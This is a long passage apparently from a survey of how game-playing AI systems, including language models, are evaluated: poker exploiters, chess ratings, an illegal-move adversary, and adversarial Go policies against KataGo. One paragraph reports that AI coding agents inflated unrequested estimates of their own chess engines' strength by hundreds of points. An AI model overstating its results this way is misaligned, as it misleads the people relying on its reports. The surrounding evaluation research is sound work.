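bet = f · pot + (1 − f) · [w′ · (pot + b) − (1 − w′) · (owed + b)]

Take a pot of 10, nothing owed, and a chance of winning of 0.4. Checking is worth 0.4 · 10 = 4. A bet of 10 would make the bot fold half of its possible hands, and LBR's chance against the other half is 0.3. The bet is worth

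0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · [0.3 · 20 − 0.7 · 10] = 5 − 0.5 = 4.5

LBR therefore bets, because the profit from the bot's folds outweighs the money LBR would lose on average when the bot called. LBR's chance of winning is 0.4 overall and 0.3 against the hands that stay in, so it must be 0.5 against the hands that fold. The bot is therefore folding hands that would have won half the time. If it folded only 40% of its hands and LBR's chance against the rest were still 0.3, the bet would be worth 3.4 and LBR would check.

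LBR often misses the best play because its calculation ignores all betting after the current move. But it makes only legal moves and has no access to the bot's actual cards, so its average winnings cannot exceed those of the true best response. Those winnings are therefore a lower bound on the bot's exploitability.

Querying the bot takes most of the computation. With n bet sizes to consider, a hand takes up to 1,326n + 1 times as much computation as an ordinary one. The factor is only about n + 1 for bots that work out their play for all possible hole cards at once, as some do.

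### What it found in the competition bots

Lisý and Bowling tested four bots from the Annual Computer Poker Competition: the 2013 and 2014 versions of Hyperborean, from the University of Alberta, and Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in 2016. All four relied on abstraction. Their developers had grouped similar hands, allowed only a few bet sizes, and computed a near-perfect strategy for this smaller game. During play, each bot looked up the group its cards belonged to and rounded the opponent's bets to sizes allowed in the smaller game.

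In each test, LBR played 50,000 hands and then the same 50,000 deals with the seats swapped, so that good cards helped both sides equally. The table gives LBR's winnings in mbb per hand. The 56 bet sizes run from a twentieth of the pot to about 95 times the pot, plus all-in.

| LBR's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
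| Pot-sized bet or all-in, last two rounds only | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds only | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

With 97.5% confidence, every bot was exploitable for more than 3,180 mbb per hand. Each would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every hand. Yet the matches between the top three bots of 2016 were all decided by less than 24 mbb. Judged by those matches, the bots were nearly equal and possibly close to perfect. (The developers of the 2016 winner, Baby Tartanian8, could not take part in the LBR test before the deadline.)

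The different settings also help to show why the bots lost. LBR won most of its money with pot-sized and all-in bets, which the bots' simplified games almost always included, so rounding of unfamiliar bets cannot explain most of the losses. Lisý and Bowling blame card grouping, which makes a bot play different hands as if they were the same.

Act1 had the lowest bound of the four, even though Slumbot had beaten it in the competition. Moravčík and colleagues describe the two as statistically indistinguishable in direct play, so the defeat may have been luck. Either way, the match did not indicate a gap in exploitability. The gap is uncertain because 3,302 and 4,020 are both lower bounds, and a stronger exploiter might find more exploitability in Act1 than in Slumbot.

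### Testing the exploiter on players of known weakness

To see how much LBR misses, Lisý and Bowling first ran it against simple players that ignore their cards.

One of them always calls. Its best response is to check until all the cards are out and then go all-in with any hand that is more likely than not to win. That happens in half of all hands, and the all-in bet wins three quarters of the time. With 200 big blinds at stake, the best response earns

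½ · (¾ − ¼) · 200 = 50 big blinds per hand

LBR's result depended heavily on when it could bet. It won nothing when it could only fold or call, 34 big blinds when it could bet in every round, 49 when it could bet in the last two rounds, and the full 50 when it could bet only in the last. It went all-in as soon as it was allowed to bet and was more likely than not to win, and it sometimes lost the hand because of later cards. Going all-in early also explains why LBR won so little from three of the competition bots when it could use 56 bet sizes in all rounds.

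Testers should therefore run LBR under several settings and keep the largest result. Taking the largest of several noisy averages overstates a weakness somewhat, but here the results differ by thousands of mbb between settings, and the margins of error are mostly below 160.

LBR failed against a fifth bot, "Full Cards". This bot did not group its cards, but its strategy covered only folding, calling, betting the pot and going all-in. Restricting both players to those options makes the game small enough to compute a full best response, which wins 90 mbb per hand against the bot. LBR with the same options lost 536 mbb per hand. That result is a valid lower bound on the bot's exploitability, but it is useless because exploitability cannot be negative.

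The 90 mbb result was also misleading. When LBR could use all 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 mbb from the same bot. A few sizes unfamiliar to the bot were enough to win 1,849 mbb. The bot had to round unfamiliar bets to familiar ones, so its responses suited bets that LBR hadn't made.

More recent work applies the same check in Leduc poker, where a program can compute every best response exactly. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) includes a set of weak players that each lose between 0.20 and 1.84 chips a hand to a best response, through many small errors rather than a single blunder. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) reports an exploiter's winnings as a fraction of the best possible, so that results against very weak and slightly weak players can be compared. It leaves out one near-perfect player because even a best response wins only about 0.001 big blinds a hand against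 that player, so noise would dominate the fraction.

### DeepStack and later bots

DeepStack, a bot that Moravčík and colleagues built to avoid these faults, solves a small look-ahead game each time it has to act, starting from the exact cards and chips on the table. A neural network estimates what happens beyond the look-ahead. Because DeepStack does this instead of storing a strategy for a simplified game, it never has to round an opponent's bet.

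LBR lost between 383 and 775 mbb per hand to DeepStack under four settings, including one aimed at the second betting round, where DeepStack depends most on its neural network. The researchers conclude that finding DeepStack's flaws would take a more sophisticated search, and they do not claim that it has none. Their caution is justified, because LBR also lost to Full Cards under some settings. But the setting with 56 bet sizes, which beat Full Cards, failed against DeepStack, so DeepStack probably lacks that particular fault.

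DeepStack also played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won 492 mbb per hand. Because luck matters so much in poker, the researchers used a correction called AIVAT, which estimates how much each deal and each of DeepStack's random choices helped or hurt, and subtracts that amount. The corrected result is right on average even if the estimates are poor. Here it was 486 mbb per hand, and the correction reduced the margin of error from 220 to 40. The correction could also reverse the result for a single player. The top-ranked professional won 515 mbb per hand from DeepStack over 3,000 hands, but the corrected figure was a loss of 70.

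Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) report a similar LBR result in *OpenHoldem* for a bot that learned by playing earlier versions of itself. LBR lost to it by about 336 mbb per hand over 40,000 hands. They take this as a sign of low exploitability, but the evidence is weaker than for DeepStack because they report only one figure and do not say which bet sizes LBR could use. Their study also gives a reason for caution about using past competition winners as benchmarks, because a bot that followed rules written by skilled players beat Slumbot, the 2018 winner, by 57 mbb.

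LBR is still in use and now takes little computing time. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) applies it to successive versions of a hold'em program, with LBR allowed to bet only in the last two rounds. Each LBR test took about 12 processor-hours, compared with 120 for a match with Slumbot. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) adapts LBR to competitive Pokémon battles, where players also hide information from each other. One of its programs was competitive against fixed opponents but lost to LBR in every mode of play.

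### Exact figures in smaller games

Other researchers avoid the problem by testing their methods in smaller games. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) provides exact exploitability calculations for five large games and uses them to compare learning methods over more than 7,000 training runs. In those runs, methods designed for hidden information did no better than general-purpose ones. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses exact exploitability in games more than 10,000 times the size of Leduc poker, and uses head-to-head matches for larger ones.

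To get an exact figure for a learned program, as in *NashDreamer* (2026), the tester must record the neural network's move probabilities in every situation the game allows, then compute the best response over the full game. NashDreamer learns its own model of the game, but the calculation uses the true rules because an error in the learned model could hide a weakness in the strategy built on it.

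These calculations can show that a change that sounds like an improvement does harm. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* reports such calculations for programs that a language model wrote. Adding a component meant to infer an opponent's hidden cards from its moves raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice. A worst-case opponent can choose its moves to mislead such a component.

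Results from a small game don't necessarily carry over to full hold'em, and many studies measure different things in the two games. *BluffJAX* (2026), for instance, reports exploitability for Leduc and the even smaller Kuhn poker, but only match results for Texas hold'em.

### Language models at the poker table

Tests of language models at full no-limit hold'em mostly use yardstick opponents. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) had each model play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that plays close to perfectly and had beaten Slumbot by 194 mbb per hand. The models received a text description of each hand and no tools. Two months later, *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested newer models against the same opponent, with and without guidance written by expert players. The table combines results from both papers.

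| Player | Result against GTO Wizard AI (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with expert guidance | −57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with expert guidance | −80 |
| GPT-5.5 | −132 |
| GPT-5.3 | −160 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 |
| Slumbot | −194 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 |
| Always folds, or checks if that is free | −646 |
| GPT-4o | −649 |
| GPT-4 | −1,362 |
| Always checks or calls | −2,411 |
| Random moves | −2,849 |

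Models have improved greatly. GPT-4 did much worse than a player who folds every hand, while GPT-5.5 without guidance lost less than a former competition winner did. The reported margins of error are at least 20 mbb, so the order of neighbouring models in the table is uncertain.

The guidance comes from a program that reads the cards and the betting, picks out the relevant advice, and limits GPT-5.5 to reasonable moves. The advice covers about 60 betting patterns and includes tables of which starting hands to play. A loss of only 57 mbb is therefore much stronger evidence about how well GPT-5.5 plays with this program than about how well it plays alone.

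Some of the models' errors were simple misreadings of their own cards. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, usually by mistaking two cards of different suits for two of the same suit, or the reverse. Claude Opus 4.6 once held a seven and a four with two more fours on the table and reasoned as if it held a king and a queen.

Provost and colleagues distinguish moves that lose money even against perfect play from moves that are sound in themselves but made too often or too rarely. The half-rock player in rock-paper-scissors makes only the second kind of mistake. GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponent, so mistakes of this kind lose no money against it and don't affect the results. For example, GPT-5.3 re-raised an opening bet only with its very best hands and called with almost all the others. An opponent who noticed this could fold to the re-raises and lose little. Provost and colleagues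 think the models are probably highly exploitable, but their benchmark does not measure by how much.

Losses to a near-perfect opponent can greatly understate how exploitable a player is. The always-call player lost about 2.4 big blinds per hand to GTO Wizard AI but would lose about 50 to the best response to its strategy, so GTO Wizard AI won less than 5% of what the best response would win. That share could be quite different for a language model, whose mistakes are subtler, so nobody can convert GPT-5.5's loss of 132 into an exploitability.

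In principle, LBR could supply a bound, but the queries would be expensive. The 5,000 hands with GPT-5.3 cost $1,041, or about 21 cents each. With two bet sizes, LBR can need up to 2,653 times as much computation per hand. At the same price, that would be roughly $550 a hand, or $2.8 million for 5,000 hands. Even this estimate assumes that one query returns the model's move probabilities, not just a single move. A cheaper model or a smaller sample of situations would reduce the cost.

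Tests that take fewer resources to run support narrower claims. *PokerBench* tests models on a fixed set of 11,000 poker decisions. Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle run a tournament in which models play one another, and the results only rank those models relative to each other. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) presents the tournament as a test of calculated risk.

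A win over Slumbot is also limited evidence, given the weaknesses LBR found in the 2016 version. In *SpinGPT*, Maugin and Cazenave (2025) trained a language model on expert and computer-generated poker decisions. The model beat Slumbot by 134 ± 129 mbb per hand over 30,000 hands, so even the size of the win is very uncertain.

Luck can determine the results of shorter matches. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), models played 100 hands each against Slumbot. Qwen3-4B, a small model, gained an average of 1,535 mbb per hand, while the far larger GPT-5 lost 730. In DeepStack's matches with professionals, the uncorrected margin of error after 3,000 hands was at least 575 mbb. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of hands, so the same variance per hand would give a margin of about 3,150 mbb over 100 hands, more than the 2,265 mbb difference between the two models.

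## Chess opponents for language models

Chess has no hidden information, so an engine can calculate from the full position on every move. The best engines have been stronger than any human for about two decades. A language model would lose nearly every game against one at full strength, whether it played like a beginner or a club champion. Some testers therefore weaken the engine until the games are close, then calculate the model's strength from its score. Others build an opponent that is programmed with the rules but no strategy, and that chooses moves meant to lead the model into an illegal move.

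### From a score to a rating

Chess players express strength as an Elo rating, in which only the differences between ratings carry meaning. If a system has rating R and its opponent has rating Q, the system's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Q − R)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A player's expected score is 0.5 against an equally rated opponent and 1/11 against one rated 400 points higher.

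To rate a system, a tester runs the formula backwards. Suppose a language model scores 25% against an engine rated 1,320. It earns one point for every three of the engine's, so

R = 1,320 + 400 · log₁₀(1/3) = 1,320 − 191 = 1,129

When a model has played several engines, usually no single rating fits every result. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) holds the engines' ratings fixed and chooses the rating at which the model's expected scores add up to the points it won. The same method gives a standard error, which is one divided by the square root of the total information from all games. Each game contributes E(1 − E) · (ln 10/400)², where E is the model's expected score in that game. For 30 games at an expected score of 0.25, the standard error is 73 points, so the 95% interval around a rating of 1,129 is about 985 to 1,273.

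The information a game gives about a model's rating is proportional to E(1 − E), where E is the model's expected score, so it is greatest when the players are equal. One game against an equal opponent gives as much information as almost nine games against an opponent from which the model takes only 3% of the points. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore matches each new model with opponents of similar strength whose ratings are well established, and gets a reliable rating in about 30 games. If a model loses every game, no finite rating fits the results, and the *LLM Chess Leaderboard* leaves the entry blank.

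### Weakened engines and their labels

The simplest way to weaken an engine is to limit how many positions it examines. Another way is to make it err at random. At its lower skill levels, Stockfish adds random amounts to the scores of its best candidate moves before choosing one, and the amounts grow as the level falls. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) combines both methods and plays its models against Stockfish at levels 0 to 5 with a cap of 100,000 positions per move. Maia, a family of neural networks, instead imitates human players of a given rating.

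Engine makers often publish a rating for each level, but these ratings can be badly wrong when used to rate language models. A rating is relative to a pool of players, so the same program can have different ratings on chess.com, on Lichess (another large chess site) and in tournaments of FIDE, the international chess federation. An engine's strength also depends on how long it may think. Frisoni and colleagues use Stockfish's official ratings while capping the number of positions it searches. If the official ratings come from games with longer searches, the capped engine is weaker than its official rating and the models' ratings come out too high.

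The number in a Maia model's name is the rating of the human players it imitates, not its own rating. On Lichess, Maia-1100 is rated about 1,630 (Liu and colleagues give about 1,600) and Maia-1900 about 1,820. With those ratings, Maia-1900 should score about 75% against Maia-1100, rather than the 99% expected from their names.

Any error in an engine's rating carries over in full to the rating of the system tested against it. A language model that scored 25% against Maia-1100 would be rated 909 if the tester used the 1100 in the engine's name, and about 1,440 if the tester used the engine's Lichess rating.

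To recalibrate an engine, evaluators have it play many games under the conditions of the test against opponents with established ratings. They calculate the engine's Elo rating from the results, then hold it fixed. Kolasani and colleagues did this for a player that picks its moves at random. After 1,000 games against each of the four lowest levels of Dragon 1, a commercial engine, the random player had a rating of −122. The researchers did not recalibrate Dragon, and used its makers' estimate of 250 on the chess.com scale for level 1, plus 125 for each higher level.

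Careless calibration can produce large errors. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) had AI coding agents write 34 chess engines in 17 programming languages. The agents also estimated their engines' strength without being asked. Acher and Jézéquel then rated the engines against five calibrated ones and found that the agents' estimates were 200 to 1,100 rating points too high. The agents had played too few games and played them too fast for the engines to search properly.

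### LLM Chess and newer results

In LLM Chess, the language model plays Black. On each turn it can request the board, request a list of legal moves, or make a move. It receives no record of earlier moves, and it forfeits if it keeps giving invalid answers or takes ten exchanges without moving.

Kolasani and colleagues first had 44 models play 30 games each against the random mover. Models trained to reason before answering won 45% of their games on average, and the others won less than 1%. But 72% of the non-reasoning models' games ended because the model failed to follow the instructions, so their results only partly measure chess skill. When the researchers put the board and the legal moves directly into the prompt, so that the model only had to choose a move, the score of o4-mini at low reasoning effort rose from 73% of the points to 97%.

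The best models went on to play Dragon. OpenAI's o3, at low reasoning effort, had the highest rating, 758, compared with an average of 611 for chess.com users. But its score of 71.9% against level 5 implies a rating of about 950, and its 3.0% against level 10 implies about 810 (both include the 35 points that the study adds because the model always plays Black). Both are above 758, so o3 must have done worse against the weakest levels than its rating predicts. One likely reason is that the study counted timeouts as losses, however weak the opponent was.

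Liu and colleagues had found that none of their 13 models could beat Maia-1100, but newer models are much stronger, and some can. In September 2025, Saplin reported in *Can LLMs Play Chess?* that GPT-5 could beat an average chess.com player. By early December 2026, games against Maia and other engines with fixed Lichess ratings put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at about 2,240, GPT-6 Astra at about 2,000 and Claude Fable 5.2 at about 1,870. Gemini's rating is based on only 13 games, and its 95% interval runs from 2,038 to 2,449, so the order at the top is uncertain.

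Comparing ratings from different tests can suggest progress where there is none. On this Lichess scale, o3 is rated 1,334, which is 576 points higher than in LLM Chess, but most of that difference comes from the scale. The random mover is rated 400 on the Lichess scale, the lowest rating the site allows, and −122 in LLM Chess. This puts o3 934 points above the random mover on the Lichess scale and 880 points above it in LLM Chess. The two tests may also have used different reasoning efforts.

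The newest models show a similar spread. In April 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at the top of another chess leaderboard with a rating of 1,869. On the Lichess scale, the model's rating is about 2,040 or 2,180, depending on the reasoning effort.

### Grading single moves

A game gives one result for perhaps 40 decisions. An engine can also grade each decision separately, by comparing its evaluation of the position before and after the move. Stockfish evaluates positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Kolasani and colleagues convert an advantage of c centipawns into a percentage chance of winning with a formula from Lichess:

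W = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 · c))

A move is a blunder if it lowers W by at least 30 points, a mistake if it lowers W by at least 20, and an inaccuracy if it lowers W by at least 10. Suppose a player loses a knight, worth about 300 centipawns. In an even position, W falls from 50 to 25, so the move is a mistake. If the player was 1,000 centipawns ahead, W falls only from 98 to 93, and the move gets no label because the player is still almost certain to win.

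By this measure, GPT-4.1 mini blundered on 31% of its moves and o4-mini, at medium effort, on 4%. GPT-4.1 mini chose Stockfish's preferred move 4% of the time, and o4-mini did so 20% of the time. Liu and colleagues instead compare the chosen move's chance of winning with the average chance over all legal moves. A random mover scores about zero on their measure, and an illegal move counts as −1.

Engines can also generate test questions. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) contains 100 positions, each with a single best move. A program created them by playing six random moves for each side and then letting Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength. Full-strength Stockfish then searched the finished games for positions with a single best move that the weaker version had missed. The program discarded positions where the answer was an obvious capture. About one simulated game in five yielded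 a puzzle.

Every leading model solved less than 40% of the puzzles when the benchmark came out in December 2025. Five human players tried 20 puzzles each, and the best two, with US ratings of 2,400 and 2,035, both solved 75%. A player rated 2,265 solved half, but the standard error on 20 puzzles is about 11 percentage points, so the difference may be due to chance.

An outside audit in October 2026 verified the benchmark but found that some Claude models often ran out of their token allowance before answering, which counted as failure under the original scoring. Epoch AI changed the procedure and reran the models. It could not establish which version of Stockfish had produced the answers, so another team could not be sure of reproducing them exactly.

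Near the end of a game, testers no longer need an engine's estimate. For positions with up to seven pieces, kings included, endgame tables give the exact result of perfect play. A program builds such a table by working backwards:

1. It marks every checkmate as lost for the player to move.
2. It marks a position as won if some legal move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. It marks a position as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
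4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

A move that turns a won position into a drawn one loses exactly half a point, with no judgement involved. The tables can also reveal errors in games the system wins. With king and rook against a lone king, a player with a won position can always give checkmate within 16 moves, so a system that takes 30 has played badly. A program with the tables is a perfect opponent for these endings and can choose the defence that delays checkmate longest. But as in Nim and poker, perfect play alone does not show which of several equally good moves would give this particular system the most trouble.

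### An opponent that knows only the rules

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, built an opponent to test a different competence claim, that a model has learned the rules of chess. They trained small language models only on game records, in which "e2e4" means that a piece moved from square e2 to square e4. Such a model is never shown a board. It gives each possible next move a probability and plays the most likely one.

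Let s be a sequence of legal moves, W(s) the set of legal moves that could follow it, and m(s) the move that the model plays. The model is sound if

m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal sequence s that does not end the game

Under this definition, a model's soundness does not depend on how good its moves are. A single illegal reply to a legal sequence of moves proves the model unsound, so the tester searches for such a reply.

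The strongest of their adversaries plays White and always moves legally. On each turn it does the following:

1. It lists its own legal moves.
2. For each one, it asks the model how likely every reply would be.
3. It notes the probability of the likeliest illegal reply.
4. It plays the move for which that probability is highest.

In symbols, where M(b | s, a) is the probability that the model gives to reply b after sequence s and move a, the adversary chooses the legal move a that maximises

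max M(b | s, a), taken over all replies b that are illegal after a

Suppose the adversary, playing White, has three legal moves, and the model's most likely illegal replies to them have probabilities of 2%, 35% and 10%. The adversary plays the second move. If the model's most likely legal reply to that move has a probability of 40%, the model plays it, and the adversary tries again on its next turn. If the most likely legal reply has a probability of only 30%, the model plays the illegal one and fails.

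The adversary needs access to the model's move probabilities but not to its internals. Those probabilities also give it a sign of whether it is making progress, which Timbers and colleagues' chess exploiter lacked. The search is slow, taking about 29 seconds a game in one of the larger tests, compared with one second for a random mover.

The opponent must list legal moves correctly, or it will report errors that the model did not make. Chess programmers check this by having the program count the possible move sequences from the starting position. It should find 20 sequences of one move, 400 of two and 8,902 of three, and reference counts are available for longer sequences. Acher and Jézéquel regard agreement with these counts as strong evidence that a program generates moves correctly.

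### What the adversary found

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models, using six collections of games and four training methods. Each had 86 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They tested every model in 1,000 games that began with different openings from its own training data. The table gives results for models trained in the ordinary way, to predict the next item in the record.

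| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary games | Failed against random mover | Failed against adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random games | 96.34% | 95.4% | 99.6% |
| 10 million random games | 99.86% | 67.3% | 97.2% |
| 16 million human games | 99.85% | 10.7% | about 39% |
| The same, after 20 random opening moves | – | 24.4% | 66.7% |
| The same, after 60 random opening moves | – | 49.5% | 86.4% |

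None of the 24 models was sound, and most failed in nearly every game against the adversary. The model trained on 10 million random games made a legal move 99.86% of the time in ordinary games, so a tester who looked only at that figure would have concluded that it knew the rules.

Besides illegal moves, the researchers counted it as a failure when the model declared the game over too early. For the model trained on 10 million random games, early endings made up 50.2 of the 97.2 percentage points and illegal moves 44.5. Every game in its training data ended according to the rules, so it was not imitating players who resign. Against the random mover, illegal moves made up only 9.3 points, which suggests that the adversary is far better at provoking them. This comparison is less certain, because the published breakdown accounts for only 25.7 of the random mover's 67.3 points.

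The model trained on human games from Lichess looked much sounder at first. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that it had learned to predict sensible moves and so kept the game in familiar positions. They tested this by starting games with random legal moves, which lead to positions that people rarely reach. When games began with 60 such moves, 30 by each side, the adversary's success rate more than doubled, so the model's good record had depended on the starting position.

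Even these figures are lower bounds on how often someone could make the models fail. A variant of the adversary that sums the probabilities of all illegal replies, instead of taking the largest, beat the Lichess model in 48% of games from familiar openings, compared with 39% for the original.

Three other ways of choosing White's moves did worse. One used a probe, a small classifier that reads the position of the pieces from the model's internal calculations. It chose the moves that most confused the probe, and did worse than random moves against the model trained on 10 million random games. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model and a probe together. The probe read the board almost perfectly on ordinary games, but the model still failed in 97.6% of games against the main adversary. The model contained the information about the board but apparently made little use of it when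 choosing moves.

Models can also differ in ways the success rate doesn't measure. Training on the full set of legal moves, instead of the one move in the record, left the failure rate for 10 million random games at 99.2%. But games against the adversary lasted 81 moves on average instead of 52, so the model was harder to break.

### Strength, rules and reasoning outside chess

Strength at chess is separate from soundness, which means obeying the rules in every position. A program that picks at random from the list of legal moves is perfectly sound, but its rating is −122. Balogh and Jelasity's adversary would play chess very badly, since its choice of moves doesn't account for losing its pieces, so beating it is not evidence of strength. A high rating also does not show that a model is sound.

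Yardstick tests often measure playing strength and rule knowledge together. When Kolasani and colleagues took away the list of legal moves, Grok 3 Mini's score against the random mover fell from 63% to 37%, and o4-mini's from 95% to 87%. A tester who wants to measure only strength can supply the list. Liu and colleagues measure rule knowledge separately by naming a square and asking the model to identify the piece on it and list that piece's legal moves. Some questions name a square that is empty or holds a piece of the side that isn't to move. Reasoning models such as o3 answered almost perfectly, but the positions came from ordinary games rather than from an adversary.

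The same caution applies to the strongest models of late 2026. In the games on the Lichess scale, 99.8% of Gemini 4 Carbon's moves and 99.5% of GPT-6 Astra's were legal at the first attempt. The small model trained on random games had a similar record before the adversary made it fail. Large models may still be much sounder, because they can work through a position before answering, but that also makes them harder to test this way. A model that reasons at length does not have a simple list of move probabilities, so the tester would have to sample many answers to every legal move.

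Neither kind of opponent tests reasoning outside chess. Kolasani and colleagues compared chess ratings with scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and found a correlation of 0.69. The p-value was 0.09, which corresponds to only seven models, so the relationship could be chance. Individual models give reasons for doubt:

- GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, released in 2023 and not trained to reason step by step, has a rating of about 1,640 on the Lichess scale. GPT-5.4, released in 2026, has about 1,150 at high reasoning effort.
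- GPT-5.5 did better at poker without guidance than any other language model in the results above. On the Lichess scale its chess rating is between about 380 and 520, depending on the reasoning effort, and the random mover's is 400. Forfeits for illegal moves may account for part of this.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on chess games and found that it also improved at programming, mathematics and logic. This suggests that training on chess can help elsewhere, but it does not mean that a model's chess rating predicts how well it reasons about other things. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) describes existing chess evaluations of language models as "ad hoc and narrow in scope". Epoch AI calls the broader significance of chess "low", though it thinks its chess puzzles plausibly measure spatial reasoning and planning.

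The finding about rules is similarly limited. It shows that small models can learn to make legal chess moves almost all the time without having learned the rules completely. It doesn't show whether a large model has the same kind of gap in what it has learned about, say, tax law.

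## Opponents that learn to beat one system: Go and other large games

Local best response can value a poker hand with little computation because it assumes that nobody will bet again. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for Go, where the value of a move can depend on a fight that happens much later. When a tester knows a game's rules but has no good rule of thumb for judging positions, the exploiter can learn to judge them by playing the system under test repeatedly.

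### Turning the game into a one-player problem

Timbers and colleagues freeze the system under test, as they did with their AlphaZero-style Go program, so its replies in each position have fixed probabilities, such as a 70% chance of capturing. The exploiter can then treat those replies as chance events. Since only the exploiter is still learning, this is a one-player problem, and the strategy that solves it is the best response to the frozen system.

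Their method, approximate best response, combines tree search with a neural network. The exploiter chooses each move as follows:

1. If the game hides information, it calculates how likely each of the system's possible hands is, using the system's own move probabilities, and draws one at random.
2. It follows a line of play forward from the current position. On its own turns it takes the move with the highest search score. On the system's turns it queries the system and draws a move from the probabilities it gets back.
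3. When the line reaches a new position, the neural network estimates the final result. If the game is over, the rules supply the result.
4. It adds this result to the running average of every move along the line, then starts another line.
5. After a set number of lines, it chooses a move according to how often the search tried each one.

The search score balances moves that have done well against moves the search has hardly tried. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, use this version for Go:

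score = V + α · P · √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

V is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the network gives it, n is how many times the search has tried it, N is how many times the search has visited the current position, and α is a constant. If α = 1 and N = 101, a move with V = 0.5, P = 0.2 and n = 39 scores 0.5 + 0.2 · 10/40 = 0.55. A second move with V = 0.3, P = 0.3 and n = 9 scores 0.3 + 0.3 · 10/10 = 0.6. The search therefore tries the second move next, even though its average is lower.

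The network learns from finished games. If z is the result, v the network's estimate of it, π(a) the share of the search spent on move a, and p(a) the network's probability for that move, training reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large network weights. The network's estimates move towards the real results and its move probabilities towards the choices of the search, which makes the next search better.

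The method works best with access to the system's move probabilities. If the system returns only moves, Timbers and colleagues suggest querying it repeatedly or training a second network to imitate it. A poor imitation weakens the exploiter, but the exploiter's winnings against the real system are still a lower bound on that system's exploitability.

### Accuracy and cost

Timbers and colleagues first tested the method on players simple enough that they knew exactly how much a best response would win. Against a player that moves at random, the method won 98% of that amount in Leduc poker, 95% to 97% in three sizes of the card game Goofspiel, and 96% to 99% on four small maps of the pursuit game Scotland Yard.

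In limit hold'em, they could also compare it with local best response. The table gives winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, summed over both seats.

| Player under test | Approximate best response | Local best response | Exact best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always calls | 2,270 | 2,310 | 2,330 |
| Moves at random | 7,960 | 5,690 | 8,800 |

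Local best response does slightly better than the learned exploiter against the always-call player, because its assumption that nobody will bet again always holds for that player. The assumption fails against the random player, which keeps raising and folding, so local best response finds only 65% of that player's weakness, while the learned exploiter finds 90%. In no-limit hold'em, against a player that calls half the time and raises half the time, the learned exploiter won 47.9 big blinds per hand, compared with 24.4 for the best published result of local best response.

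The learned method takes far more computation. In Leduc poker it took 150 seconds, five million times as long as the 30 microseconds for local best response. Each of the larger experiments used about 128 of Google's specialised AI chips to play games and four more to train the network. In small games there is little reason to use an estimate, and *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* computes its best responses exactly by linear programming.

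A tester can train several exploiters and keep the highest figure, as with the different settings of local best response. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which covers games with very many players, trains three exploiters with different learning methods and starting points, and measures each over 1,000 games.

### What to do when the exploiter never wins

Timbers and colleagues' chess exploiter probably failed against the later versions of their program because it never won a game to learn from. Wang and colleagues faced the same problem with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their exploiter started with a random network and would have lost almost every game, so they first trained it against early versions of KataGo, whose developer had published the whole training history. Each time the exploiter won often enough, they switched to a later version, and after the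 last version they let KataGo search more before each move. Timbers and colleagues had varied only the amount of search. Wang and colleagues also trained their exploiter's network to predict other things, such as which player would own each point on the board at the end, so it could learn even from lost games.

The same approach might have helped in chess, since the exploiter there beat an early version of the program. The approach requires the developer to share old versions, which is more access than most outside testers get.

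### The attacks on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass. The player who controls more of the board wins, after the score is adjusted to compensate the player who moved second.

KataGo combines a neural network with tree search, and more search makes it stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that without search it plays like one of the top 100 European players, and that it plays much better than any human when it searches 4,096 positions per move. They could run its network on any position but could not see its weights.

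The first exploiter learned to make KataGo pass too early. The exploiter then passed too, ending the game while it was ahead under the scoring rule in use. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training the exploiter took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

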